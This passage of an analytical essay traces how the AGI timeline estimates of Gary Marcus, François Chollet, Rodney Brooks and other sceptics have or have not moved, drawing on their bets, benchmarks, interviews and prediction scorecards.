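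In early January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On a related question, forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed AI achievements would happen before 2030. They expected him to win on the 2027 terms but lose on terms close to those he had offered Musk.

### Three years, ten years and 2100

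In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI* (March 2025), Marcus criticised the journalist for being too certain that AGI was imminent, though he agreed that it would matter a lot when it came. Later that year he reviewed *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo's group in which AI surpasses people within about three years. He wrote in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that he highly doubted AGI would arrive in three years but "can't absolutely promise you it won't happen in 10".

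The second half of that sentence contains the earliest possibility he has left open in his own words. It is a weak claim, since anyone who gives AGI even a 2% chance by 2035 could agree with it. He was also arguing for regulation, which gave him a reason to mention early possibilities, and in the next sentence he warns that the world is unprepared now and may still be unprepared in ten years. Elsewhere in the review he estimates that the scenario is too early "by years if not decades", which covers anything from about 2030 to the second half of the century.

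In the review's one calculation, Marcus supposes that the scenario needs eight unlikely things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, and multiplies to get about 4 in 100 billion. The result is so small mainly because he treats the events as independent, which he does for simplicity. If the first event made the other seven certain, the answer would be 5%. The figure is the probability of one detailed story that ends with AI replacing humanity, not his probability of AGI, which could also arrive by a route that the story doesn't describe.

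The widest range associated with Marcus comes from an interview with the broadcaster Andrew Keen. According to the notes for that episode of Keen On America, Marcus said that AGI won't come in 2027 or perhaps even by 2050, but "confidently predicts" that it will come by 2100. The notes are undated but mention his "2024 book", so the interview probably took place in 2025. Keen gives the years in his own words, and the only statement about timing that he quotes directly from Marcus is "of course we are getting to AGI eventually".

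After Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo "is now with me in thinking we probably won't see AGI this decade". He added flatly that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The two agree less than the quote suggests, because Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030 and Marcus gave no median.

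### Superhuman by 2027, and the mathematics of 2026

On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level. Two days later, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus wrote that he seriously doubted it. He complained that Musk had "quietly" moved an old prediction from 2025 to 2027, and said he had again offered Musk a $1 million bet and received no reply. He also wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet, a judgment that is hard to reconcile with how well models now write machine-checked mathematics. About a week later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he described superintelligence as "not true yet, though presumably true eventually".

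Marcus gave a clearer indication of what might change his mind when he commented on mathematics that autumn. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. The next day, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could be a clever use of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, with no generality at all. He thought nobody outside OpenAI could tell, because the company had disclosed so little about its method. He said he would look for whether the method works outside mathematics.

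On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians had checked it by the next day. Marcus called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), but he denied that it meant AGI had arrived and gave no new date.

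His first reason was that AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. This isn't convincing, because his own definition requires ability comparable to a human's, and hardly any human could have proved the Riemann hypothesis with or without help. His second reason, which is better, was that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Biology and business have nothing like it, and a computer can't check a business plan line by line. So success in mathematics may be a poor guide to how soon AI will master other work.

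Marcus compared the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which amazed people but didn't generalise to much. He had made nearly the same argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, when he said that applying the technology behind the Go program AlphaGo to reading wouldn't get you anywhere. The comparison is weaker now, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude, a general-purpose language model, can also read novels and write software.

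### Did his estimate move?

The table lists his main statements with the least that each commits him to.

| When | Target | What he said | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Human-level intelligence | At some point | No date |
| May 2022 | Three of five tasks, later by a single system | Offered an even bet against 2029 | Probably 2030 or later |
| January 2023 | Flexible, general AI | Quite possibly before the end of the century | Possibly by 2100 |
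| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Offered to bet against the end of 2025 | Probably 2026 or later |
| December 2024 | Eight of ten mental tasks | Bet against the end of 2027 | Very little, given the odds |
| 2025 | AGI | Highly doubts three years, can't rule out ten | Probably after 2028, possibly by 2035 |
| Probably 2025 | AGI | Not 2027, perhaps not by 2050, but by 2100 (Keen's paraphrase) | Between 2028 and 2100 |
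| After Kokotajlo's revision | AGI | Not in Trump's second term, probably not this decade | After January 2029, probably 2030 or later |
| September 2026 | Superhuman at everything digital | Seriously doubts the end of 2027 | Probably 2028 or later |

Nearly all of these dates are lower bounds, and Marcus could have made every statement on the list without changing his mind. Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year from 2025 onwards. At any of the three rates below, he could consistently highly doubt that AGI will arrive within three years, refuse to rule it out within ten, think that 2050 may be too early, and expect it by the end of the century.

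| Chance each year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 4% | 11% | 26% | 60% | 2082 |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 40% | 78% | 2059 |
| 3.5% | 10% | 30% | 59% | 93% | 2044 |

The medians are 38 years apart. Marcus could have moved from the first row to the last since 2023 without contradicting anything he had said. The first row is consistent with "quite possibly" this century, his phrase from January 2023, and the last is consistent with a confident prediction of AGI by 2100. The case that his central expectation moved by decades therefore depends on the word "confidently", which Keen supplied, and that is too little evidence to call it a shift.

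Marcus has softened his position somewhat. In 2022 he was arguing about a seven-year timeline, and in 2025 he said, unprompted, that ten years might be enough. In 2023 he called LLMs a detour, but in October 2026 he conceded that OpenAI's undisclosed system might be a real step towards AGI. Much else has stayed the same. In January 2023 he described ChatGPT as a "dress rehearsal" for more powerful AI, and in December 2025 he used the same words for LLMs in general, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*.

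One might have expected Marcus's date to move because, as critics point out, new models keep passing his tests. According to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-3 solved most of the problems he had set for GPT-2, and GPT-4 solved most of a new list that GPT-3 had failed. Marcus can answer that he offered these problems as symptoms of an underlying weakness. He wrote after GPT-3 that more data gives a better approximation to language but not trustworthy intelligence. On that view, a model can solve every problem on his lists without bringing AGI any closer.

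The other reason comes from his own argument in 2023, when he expected AGI this century partly because he expected the field to look beyond pure LLMs within five years. At a conference in 2026, he argued that the big AI companies had quietly begun to use the symbolic methods he favours, for instance in Anthropic's coding tool, according to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*. If he is right, the field has started to change direction before his deadline of early 2028, and by his own reasoning AGI this century should now look more likely than it did. He hasn't given a new date on that basis.

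Marcus doesn't describe any of these statements as a change of mind. He tends to present them as evidence that he was right, and quotes his old posts to show it. He writes instead about revisions by Musk, whom he accuses of hiding them, and by Kokotajlo, whom he welcomes to his side. The corrections Marcus has made openly, such as the single-system rule in the 2029 bet, changed the terms but not the year.

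## Why did François Chollet halve his estimate in 2025?

Chollet's estimate is easier to follow than LeCun's or Marcus's because he said beforehand what evidence would change his mind. When that evidence arrived, he gave a new estimate of the time left until AGI and explained it. His standard goes back to a paper he published in 2019 while working at Google.

### A test of learning

In "On the Measure of Intelligence", Chollet argued that AI researchers were measuring skill and calling it intelligence. A program can become superb at chess through a great deal of practice, or because its programmers built in what they knew about the game. In either case, its skill at chess doesn't show how well it would learn a different game. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His formula gives a system more credit for tasks unlike those it has met before, and less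 credit the more built-in knowledge and practice it needed. AGI in this sense is a machine that learns new things about as efficiently as a person does.

Chollet's 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" gives no date for AGI, so it can't show whether GPT-3 changed his estimate the following year. The paper introduced the ARC-AGI benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules require only what a young child knows, such as counting, symmetry and what makes something an object. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

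### What he expected in June 2024

Language models had barely improved on ARC-AGI by June 2024, when Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, offered more than $1 million in prizes for progress on it. They launched the competition in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*), where Chollet said that an LLM stores a huge number of small procedures from its training data. He said it responds to a problem by fetching the procedure that fits best and filling in the new values.

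His example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed at nine. Anyone who understood the method would find a shift of nine no harder. Bigger models store more procedures and can do more jobs, but he thought this made them more skilful without making them more intelligent.

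Chollet made an exception for an entry by Jack Cole, who had scored 35% on ARC-AGI with a very small language model. Unlike ordinary LLMs, which learned nothing while people used them, Cole's system retrained itself on each puzzle as it came up. Chollet said that without this step such a model would score 1% or 2%.

Patel replied that researchers who were optimistic about LLMs also thought models needed something like this. They expected to add it within a couple of years by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. Chollet suspected that they had mistaken the hard part for the easy part, though he called it an empirical question. He doubted that an LLM would score 80% on ARC-AGI within a year. If one did without being trained on material meant to anticipate the test, he said, AI would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI.

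In the same interview he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". His reasons were that OpenAI had led the big laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement over its models had drawn money and people away from every other approach. He called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI.

### The o3 result

The optimists were right about how soon reasoning could be added. OpenAI released o1 three months after the interview, and by December 2024 its successor, o3, had scored as high as 87.5% on ARC-AGI. Chollet had doubted that any LLM would reach 80% within a year, and o3 did so in six months. He had told Patel that the ability to adapt would impress him in any kind of AI, so the result mattered even if o3 was more than an LLM. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet noted that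 scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

The result was expensive. On 400 public puzzles, ARC Prize recorded a score of 82.8% at the cheaper setting, which cost $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle. The other setting used about 172 times as much computing and scored 91.5%, with about 35 more correct answers. OpenAI hadn't set a price for it, but if the cost rose in proportion to the computing, it would have been about $1.1 million.

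OpenAI's o3 arguably met the condition Chollet had set in June. OpenAI had trained it on ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, which showed it the format and some typical rules. Strictly speaking, those puzzles are material related to the test, but there are only a few hundred of them, and Chollet had published them for people to train on. The cheating he worried about in June was generating millions of puzzles until some overlapped with the test.

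He had also warned that "with enough scale, you can always cheat", and in its high-compute setting o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. The low-compute setting is therefore better evidence, because it reached most of the high-compute score with less than a hundredth of the computing. ARC Prize denied that brute force explained the scores and called o3 "a genuine breakthrough". OpenAI later released a different version of o3 to the public, which scored lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* found that this version, at its medium setting, still scored about twice the 30% at which comparable systems had levelled off.

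In January 2025, Chollet wrote on Bluesky that passing ARC-AGI showed a system had more than zero *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He added that passing the test showed rather little about how close the system was to a human.

### Ten years, then five

In August 2025 Chollet said he expected AGI in about five years, and that a year earlier he would have said about ten. He said he had shortened his estimate because earlier models could only reapply patterns they had memorised, whereas the new ones could adapt to an unfamiliar problem while working on it.

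Chollet explained more of his reasoning in a mid-2025 talk. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he said that AI research had turned in 2024 to what he calls *test-time adaptation*, in which a system changes its own state to suit the problem it is given. He used ARC-AGI results to distinguish the effect of this adaptation from that of model size. GPT-4.5 was far larger than earlier models but scored only about 10%, while a specialised version of o3 matched human performance. If size had been responsible for o3's result, GPT-4.5 should have scored much higher.

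Chollet had believed that AGI needed fluid intelligence, which no leading model had and nobody knew how to add. Once models had some of it, one of the main reasons for expecting a long wait was gone. This explains why his date came closer, but not why the new figure should be five years rather than three or seven, because one benchmark result isn't enough to estimate how long it takes to get from a little fluid intelligence to a human amount.

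The change is also smaller than it sounds, because a year passed between the two estimates. Ten years from August 2024 is August 2034, and five years from August 2025 is August 2030, so his implied date moved by four years rather than five.

| When | What he was dating | What he said | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | An LLM scoring 80% on ARC-AGI | Skeptical that it would happen within a year | Probably after June 2025 |
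| June 2024 | The number of software engineers | Higher in five years, not lower | June 2029 |
| August 2024, as he recalled it in August 2025 | AGI | About ten years | About 2034 |
| August 2025 | AGI | About five years | About 2030 |
| March 2026 | AGI | 2030 or the early 2030s | 2030 to about 2033 |

Four years is still a big revision for a forecast this short. If both estimates are medians and each implies a constant yearly chance of AGI, Chollet raised that chance from about 7% to about 13%. At the old yearly chance, he would have put the probability of AGI by August 2030 at 29% in August 2025, instead of the 50% his new estimate implies.

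The ten-year figure is a round number he recalled from memory, and it fits badly with what he said about OpenAI. If he expected AGI in about 2034 and thought OpenAI had delayed it by five to ten years, without OpenAI it would have arrived between 2024, the year he was speaking, and 2029. He probably meant the remark as a complaint about the direction of research, and it is a poor forecast. The model that did most to shorten his estimate came from OpenAI six months later.

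The remark was still circulating in October 2026, more than two years after Chollet made it, when Afifi-Sabet (2026) put it in the headline of *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Anyone who took it for his latest opinion on AGI would miss what he has said since o3.

His date also depends on how he defines AGI. He told Patel that memorisation could automate almost anything as long as the work never changed, and that people need intelligence only to deal with novelty. By that reasoning, AI could take over many jobs well before 2030 without being AGI, so a forecast about the automation of work can't confirm or contradict his forecast.

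### The early 2030s

Chollet gave his next date in *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, a Lightcone podcast episode published on March 27, 2026. He said AGI would come in 2030 or the early 2030s, around the time of the sixth or seventh version of ARC-AGI. The third had just come out, so he expected to find several more kinds of problem that people could solve and machines could not.

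Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of the conversation, reports this date in two ways. It says in one place that he predicts AGI "by 2030", which makes 2030 the latest date, and in another that he thinks it could come "as early as 2030", which makes 2030 the earliest. Only the second wording allows for a date in the early 2030s.

His date had stayed the same or moved slightly later since August 2025. If he had repeated "about five years" in March 2026, that would have implied March 2031, which is inside his new range.

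But his description of current models had become less generous. In an interview about the new benchmark, Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that models know more than any person but have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time". According to Summify, he also said that coding agents had improved because a computer can check whether code works, and not necessarily because they had more fluid intelligence. These remarks are in tension with his reason for shortening the estimate, which was that models had learned to adapt. They don't contradict it, because he still credited models with some ability. But they suggest that he thought most of the progress needed for AGI was still to come, even though his estimate left as little as four years for it.

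Models then improved quickly on the new test. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, or 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In March Chollet had told Fast Company Middle East that even a near-perfect result would be "a step in the right direction" and short of human level, because each game takes minutes to learn and people go on learning for decades. That is a fair point about the level Astra had reached, but the speed of the improvement should count in favour of an earlier date by Chollet's own reasoning, since he shortened his estimate after o3 because of a sudden jump on a test built to resist existing methods.

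### Does the date depend on program synthesis?

Some people who accept Chollet's case against LLMs think his five-year estimate is far too short. They point out that he could be right that LLMs lack something essential and still be wrong about how soon anyone will supply it. They think the estimate assumes that the missing piece is *program synthesis*, in which an AI searches for a short program that fits a few examples, and that researchers will get it working in about five years. Their doubt is reasonable, because critics of LLMs often expect their own alternative to succeed soon.

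For an ARC-AGI puzzle, the system would search for a program that turns each example's first grid into its second. Chollet explained to Patel that such a search can find a general rule from one or two examples, whereas deep learning needs a great many. But with 100 possible operations at each step, there are 10²⁰ ten-step programs, too many to check. Chollet proposed having a neural network suggest the most likely next steps. If it could narrow the 100 choices to three at each step, about 59,000 programs would remain, and a computer could check them all quickly. Nobody has shown that a network can give such good suggestions for problems much messier than coloured grids.

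Chollet's own account of reasoning models partly answers the objection. The Decoder reports that in the mid-2025 talk he treated program synthesis and composing a new chain of reasoning as two forms of test-time adaptation, and said that both let a system reprogram itself for each task. If reasoning models already do a version of what he thought was missing, meeting his estimate would require making an existing method much better, but not inventing a new one.

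Chollet also doesn't seem to be relying on his own laboratory, Ndea, which is trying to replace neural networks with the shortest symbolic programs that explain the data. According to Summify, this approach has around a 10% to 15% chance of succeeding. If Chollet gives AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2030, Ndea has a 10% to 15% chance of building it by then, and everyone else's chance is independent of Ndea's, then everyone else would need a 41% to 44% chance, so nearly all of the forecast would depend on other people's work.

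Most of those other people are building on LLMs. In June 2024 Chollet called LLMs an off-ramp from the path to AGI, but by March 2026, according to Summify, he was saying that scaling them produces real progress but is wasteful. He announced his new date, but the change in his view of LLMs has to be inferred. Without that change, an estimate of 2030 would be hard to defend.

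## Which critics put AGI generations away, or name no year?

Rodney Brooks, like Chollet, said in advance what he should be judged on. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year until 2050. Later that year he guessed that human-level AI would take until 2200, a century after the latest date associated with Marcus.

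The software engineer Grady Booch says AGI is generations away. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, names no year but lists signs that would suggest AGI is near. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the question of when AGI will arrive has a useful answer.

### How Brooks writes a date

Brooks labels his predictions "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before January 1, 2050. Some entries give both an earliest and a latest year.

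An earliest year is a safe prediction for a pessimist, because it stays correct if the event never happens. Brooks gives a latest year or a target year for only six of the 14 entries in his table for robotics and AI. Three of those concern what academics and journalists would say about the limits of deep learning, and the others concern AI's "next big thing", robot hands and talking assistants. He names no year in the table by which a machine will be as intelligent as an animal, let alone a person.

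Brooks chose his dates with a rule of thumb based on how far a technology has developed. If nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory, he assumes it is a very long way off, and if only prototypes exist, he still expects a long wait. He is more hopeful when a version is already in wide use and only needs improvement, though even then people adopt things slowly. Engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet in 1996 because the old one was going to run out of addresses, but in 2014 the old system still carried 99% of traffic. Brooks admitted that, using his own rules, he would have predicted that everyone would be on the new system by about 2010.

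These rules suit machines that need factories, streets and regulatory approval, but they work less well for software that people can open in a browser, as ChatGPT's rapid spread showed. They are also little help in predicting how long it takes to invent something, which matters more for AGI than how long people take to adopt it.

### A mouse, a dog and a six-year-old

None of Brooks's entries mentions AGI by name. He wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly appear, and that people would be building separate solutions to separate problems "for a long, long time to come". In the entries closest to AGI, he predicted an AI system "with an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He also predicted that a robot that understands its own existence, or understands people as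 a six-year-old does, would not come in his lifetime.

Brooks set the bar at a mouse because a mouse remembers yesterday. He told Ford that every AI program was "an idiot savant living in a sea of now", with no memory of its experiences and no sense of working towards a distant goal. The mouse entry will be hard to score in 2030 because he didn't specify which of a mouse's abilities the system needs. He wrote beside the entry that he would need a whole new blog post to explain it.

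The dog and six-year-old predictions are also about robots, so an AI with no body could do every office job without disproving either. Of the three predictions, software alone could disprove only the one about a mouse.

Ford asked Brooks when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, so his answer of 2200 is a median. Brooks added that "it's just a guess". If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, a median of 2200 would imply an 11% chance that it arrives before 2050. Yet Brooks said "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050, even for AI that understands people as well as a six-year-old does. Either that prediction has about an 11% chance of being wrong, or he thinks AGI is much less likely to arrive in the early decades than in the later ones.

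The press soon reported both dates imprecisely. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that Brooks expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by 2029, although his table gives 2030 as the earliest date for that. It also said humanlike intelligence "may arrive by 2200", which makes his middle estimate sound like a deadline.

Brooks defended his prediction of a long wait by pointing to the history of deep learning. Its central algorithm dates from the 1980s, when researchers largely wrote it off along with, by his count, a hundred other ideas. It took 30 years to work well, and nobody could have known that it would succeed rather than the others. He thinks biological intelligence relies on hundreds of algorithms, so AI will need hundreds more, and nobody can predict when they will come. This is a good reason to be unsure about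 the date, but a weaker reason to choose 2200 over 2080, since unpredictable discoveries can also come early.

In 2018 he wrote that AI was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability. In the same paragraph he said that he had made up the figure and that it might be ten times too high.

### "Calm down people"

GPT-3 did not visibly change Brooks's dates. In January 2021, seven months after GPT-3 appeared, he saw no real candidate for AI's next big thing. A year later he saw two or three, all from deep learning.

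Brooks (2023) published his next review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, a month after ChatGPT appeared. "Calm down people," he wrote, adding that neither super-powerful AI nor the end of the world was imminent. He thought people were confusing *performance* with *competence*. You can safely assume that a person who can discuss an X-ray can also look out of the window and describe the weather, but an AI system's success at one task is no evidence that it can do related ones. He compared ChatGPT to a generator of dreams, which occasionally contain an insight but are a bad basis for running your life.

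He came closest to changing his date in the same post, where he wrote that he had been too optimistic in some of his predictions, and that "things will go, overall, even slower than I thought five years ago". Many forecasters were moving their dates earlier at the time. His update went the other way, but he gave no year, and "overall" covers cars and rockets as well as AI. He still seemed to be thinking in centuries. In an aside, he doubted that *neuro-symbolic* AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, could be a solid foundation for intelligent machines "over the next few centuries".

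Brooks also added five predictions without dates. One was that LLMs "may find a niche" but are not the foundation for generally intelligent systems. The "niche" part has held up poorly. By January 2026 he was praising coding assistants for real progress in a "high impact, but narrow" field, and that November, as Williams reported, Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. Brooks could reply that a proof is a performance and doesn't show whether Claude could look after an elderly person. That would defend his view of AGI, but not his use of the word "niche".

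### Fixed dates and later expectations

By January 2023, Brooks had marked 14 of his predictions as accurate and only one as too pessimistic. That one was about when venture capitalists would start to want more than deep learning in a business plan. Brooks grades his own predictions, so the grades are worth checking.

In 2018 Brooks predicted that people would agree on a next big thing "beyond deep learning" between 2023 and 2027. He later decided that LLMs were that next big thing, and the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) gave him credit for the prediction. He was right that it would be something already in progress, since researchers at Google had published the key paper in June 2017. But a stricter grader would have left the prediction open, because LLMs are deep learning. Brooks himself describes them as the same kind of network with many more layers.

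Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions had held up well, though he had been a little too optimistic overall. He said he had never altered the original dates, but the 2018 post puts the first driverless taxi service no earlier than 2022, while later tables have 2021. This small discrepancy doesn't affect his score and is unrelated to AGI.

The frozen dates can give the impression that his expectations are frozen too. His comments beside them show that several have moved later.

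| Prediction | Date set in January 2018 | What Brooks has said since |
|---|---|---|
| A talking assistant that keeps track of long-term context | Demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | He was too optimistic (January 2026) |
| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | 2030 to 2040 | Robots' dexterity will still be "pathetic" beside human hands after 2036 (March 2025) |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | In use no earlier than 2028 | Not in use this decade (January 2026) |
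| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Much further away than 2028 (July 2026) |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Date unchanged |
| A robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Date unchanged |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Date unchanged |

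The talking assistant is the most relevant to language models. Brooks gave himself half marks in January 2024 because people could now speak to ChatGPT, but it remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. Two years later he still thought a coherent assistant would need some kind of memory of past events, and probably a way to keep updating the model. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which supports his view.

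His statement about robot hands comes from five new predictions he made in March 2025 for the period up to January 1, 2036. It doesn't strictly contradict the 2018 window, because a hand could be dexterous enough to sell and still be pathetic compared with a human one. But if "dexterous" means anything close to human, he has moved the start of the window from 2030 to 2036 without editing the entry.

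None of the five gives a date for AGI, but one bears on it indirectly. Brooks points out that today's networks still rely on a simple model of the neuron from 1960 or earlier. He expects several promising replacements by 2036 but no clear winner. If AGI needs one of those replacements, it will not arrive before 2036, though Brooks doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

Brooks's doubts about robots come from a distinction he drew in 1991. A *situated* machine responds to its surroundings, and an *embodied* one has a body that exerts force on the world and senses the forces acting on it. A talking face that reacts to your expression is situated but hardly embodied, while a robot that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning when thrown in the air is embodied but not situated. A robot that helps a frail person out of bed has to be both. He thinks companies now train robots in ways that ignore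 forces and inertia, as if they were characters in a video game. If he is right, faster progress in language models won't do much to bring a robot that matches a dog or a six-year-old closer.

In July 2026 Brooks retired his long tables of predictions because most of the remaining dates were far apart. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) left his predictions about the mouse, the dog and the six-year-old unchanged and said he would return to each prediction when its date came up. His dates for general intelligence have therefore stayed the same through GPT-3, ChatGPT and the reasoning models. This stability counts for less than it would from a forecaster who published medians, because only a machine that had already reached the milestone could have contradicted a lower bound of 2030 or later.

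### A few generations

In a written exchange that Marcus published in January 2023, Grady Booch said that AGI was "more like a few generations" away. If a generation is 25 to 30 years and "a few" means three, his estimate falls between 2098 and 2113. That is close to the view of Marcus, who thought AGI would quite possibly arrive before 2100.

Booch, an engineer and historian of computing, argued partly from the field's record. Researchers had tried to build minds from analogue machines, then formal logic, then hand-written knowledge, and each group had thought it was close. Booch had studied many designs for a complete artificial mind and had worked on one himself. In every case, he said, people believed they had the right architecture and then discovered how much more there was to do. Scientists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, but nobody has built large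 numbers of artificial worms.

He also noted that evolution took about 300 million years to go from the first neurons to people, and doubted that engineers could do the remaining work in a few decades. This is the weakest part of his case, because evolution was not directed at building a mind, and engineers have often matched its results in far less time, as they did with flight.

Booch's estimate depends heavily on what he was predicting, a synthetic mind in which intelligence (reasoning and learning) is only the first stage. Consciousness and self-consciousness come next, followed by sentience and wisdom, and all of them have to work together. He expected "astonishing progress" in reasoning and learning within the next few decades. If AGI requires only flexible, general ability, that progress might be enough, which would bring his date forward by a generation or two.

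Booch made this estimate two months after ChatGPT's release and well before the first reasoning models. We can't tell from a single statement whether either changed his estimate. He said he would be delighted to be wrong about the technology, and promised Marcus a pizza if he was.

### Signs instead of a year

In a 2018 interview with Ford, Oren Etzioni said that "we're very far from AGI" but gave no year. He thought people would probably build it eventually, because he saw thought as a form of computation. He compared deep learning enthusiasts to a child who climbs to the top of a tree, points at the moon and says he is on his way there.

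Etzioni listed achievements that would show AI had entered a very different stage, which he called canaries in the coal mine. One was a single program that could handle tasks as different as using language, understanding images, playing board games and crossing the street. Another was learning from one example, as a person does after handling an unfamiliar object. The most dramatic was a robot that could build a copy of itself.

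In October 2020, four months after GPT-3 appeared, he was still discussing the signs of AGI in an interview with John Etchemendy (Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020)). By 2026 his complaints had become more practical. GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom* describes him following ChatGPT's instructions from window to window until he asked it, "Do you work for me, or do I work for you?" He saw the gap between AI that talks and AI that acts as the central problem at the time. That problem is much more immediate than the ones he listed in 2018, but it doesn't imply a date for AGI.

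A list of signs is more useful than "very far" because, if the signs appear, the person who named them ought to expect AGI sooner. Models now combine language and vision, so the first sign has partly appeared, although the same model can't also cross a street. Learning from one example is harder to judge. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but Etzioni had in mind the way a person recognises a new object from any angle after one look. No robot has built a copy of itself. Etzioni didn't say how much sooner each sign should make us expect AGI, so two people could agree about every sign and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Chollet's test worked better because he had said what a score of 80% would mean.

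Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, named no year. He told Ford that he really didn't know when AGI would come, but thought there was "a good chance" it would be after his lifetime. Ng was in his early forties, so he probably meant after about 2060. He also said that he saw no specific progress towards AGI, and that people mistook progress on narrow tasks for progress on general intelligence.

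The headline of an early 2026 interview, QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026), is consistent with that answer, but also with a date as early as 2046, which would be a considerably shorter timeline. "Decades" is the headline writer's word, so we can't tell from it whether Ng changed his estimate.

### The case for refusing

Five of the 23 experts in Ford's survey declined to guess a year, according to the chapter that the book's publisher, Packt, has put online. Many of the 23 objected that nobody knew how many obstacles remained, but a forecaster can account for that uncertainty by giving a wide range of years. Brooks shared the uncertainty and still gave the year 2200.

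Another reason for refusing to name a year is that AGI is too ill-defined to have a date. Booch partly shared this view, though he did give an estimate. He told Marcus that the term carried so much emotional and historical baggage that it was best for selling books, and that he couldn't say what the field should do next until people agreed on the goal. Etzioni told Ford that researchers could not yet define many of the problems they would have to solve, such as what common sense is.

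In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no threshold of ability at which AI's effects on the world would suddenly change. They think how people use AI is what matters to workers and governments, and that this takes time to develop and varies by industry. On this view, even a clear definition of AGI wouldn't make the date worth knowing, because nothing in particular would happen on the day a machine met it.

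Brooks's scorecards contain good evidence that the meanings of such terms drift. When he made his predictions, a flying car was a car that could also fly, but companies now use the name for electric helicopters that can't drive. A self-driving taxi used to mean one that needed no human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis met about 7,000 dark traffic lights, and some stopped and waited for a person at the company to check the scene. So many cars sent requests at once that they blocked junctions. In 2025 Brooks added a grade for this kind of problem, "hemming and hawing", which covers cases where something appears to have happened but isn't what people had promised.

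The meaning of "self-driving" changed in eight years, and the meaning of "AGI" surely can too. Brooks could still score most of his predictions because he had described what he meant. His first taxi entry, for instance, specifies fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day. Critics therefore have good reason to reject the question "When will AGI arrive?" as too vague, but that doesn't justify refusing to predict when AI will be able to do a specific list of things. The new grade also carries a risk, because a forecaster who can declare that an achievement wasn't the real thing may never have to admit that a pessimistic prediction failed.

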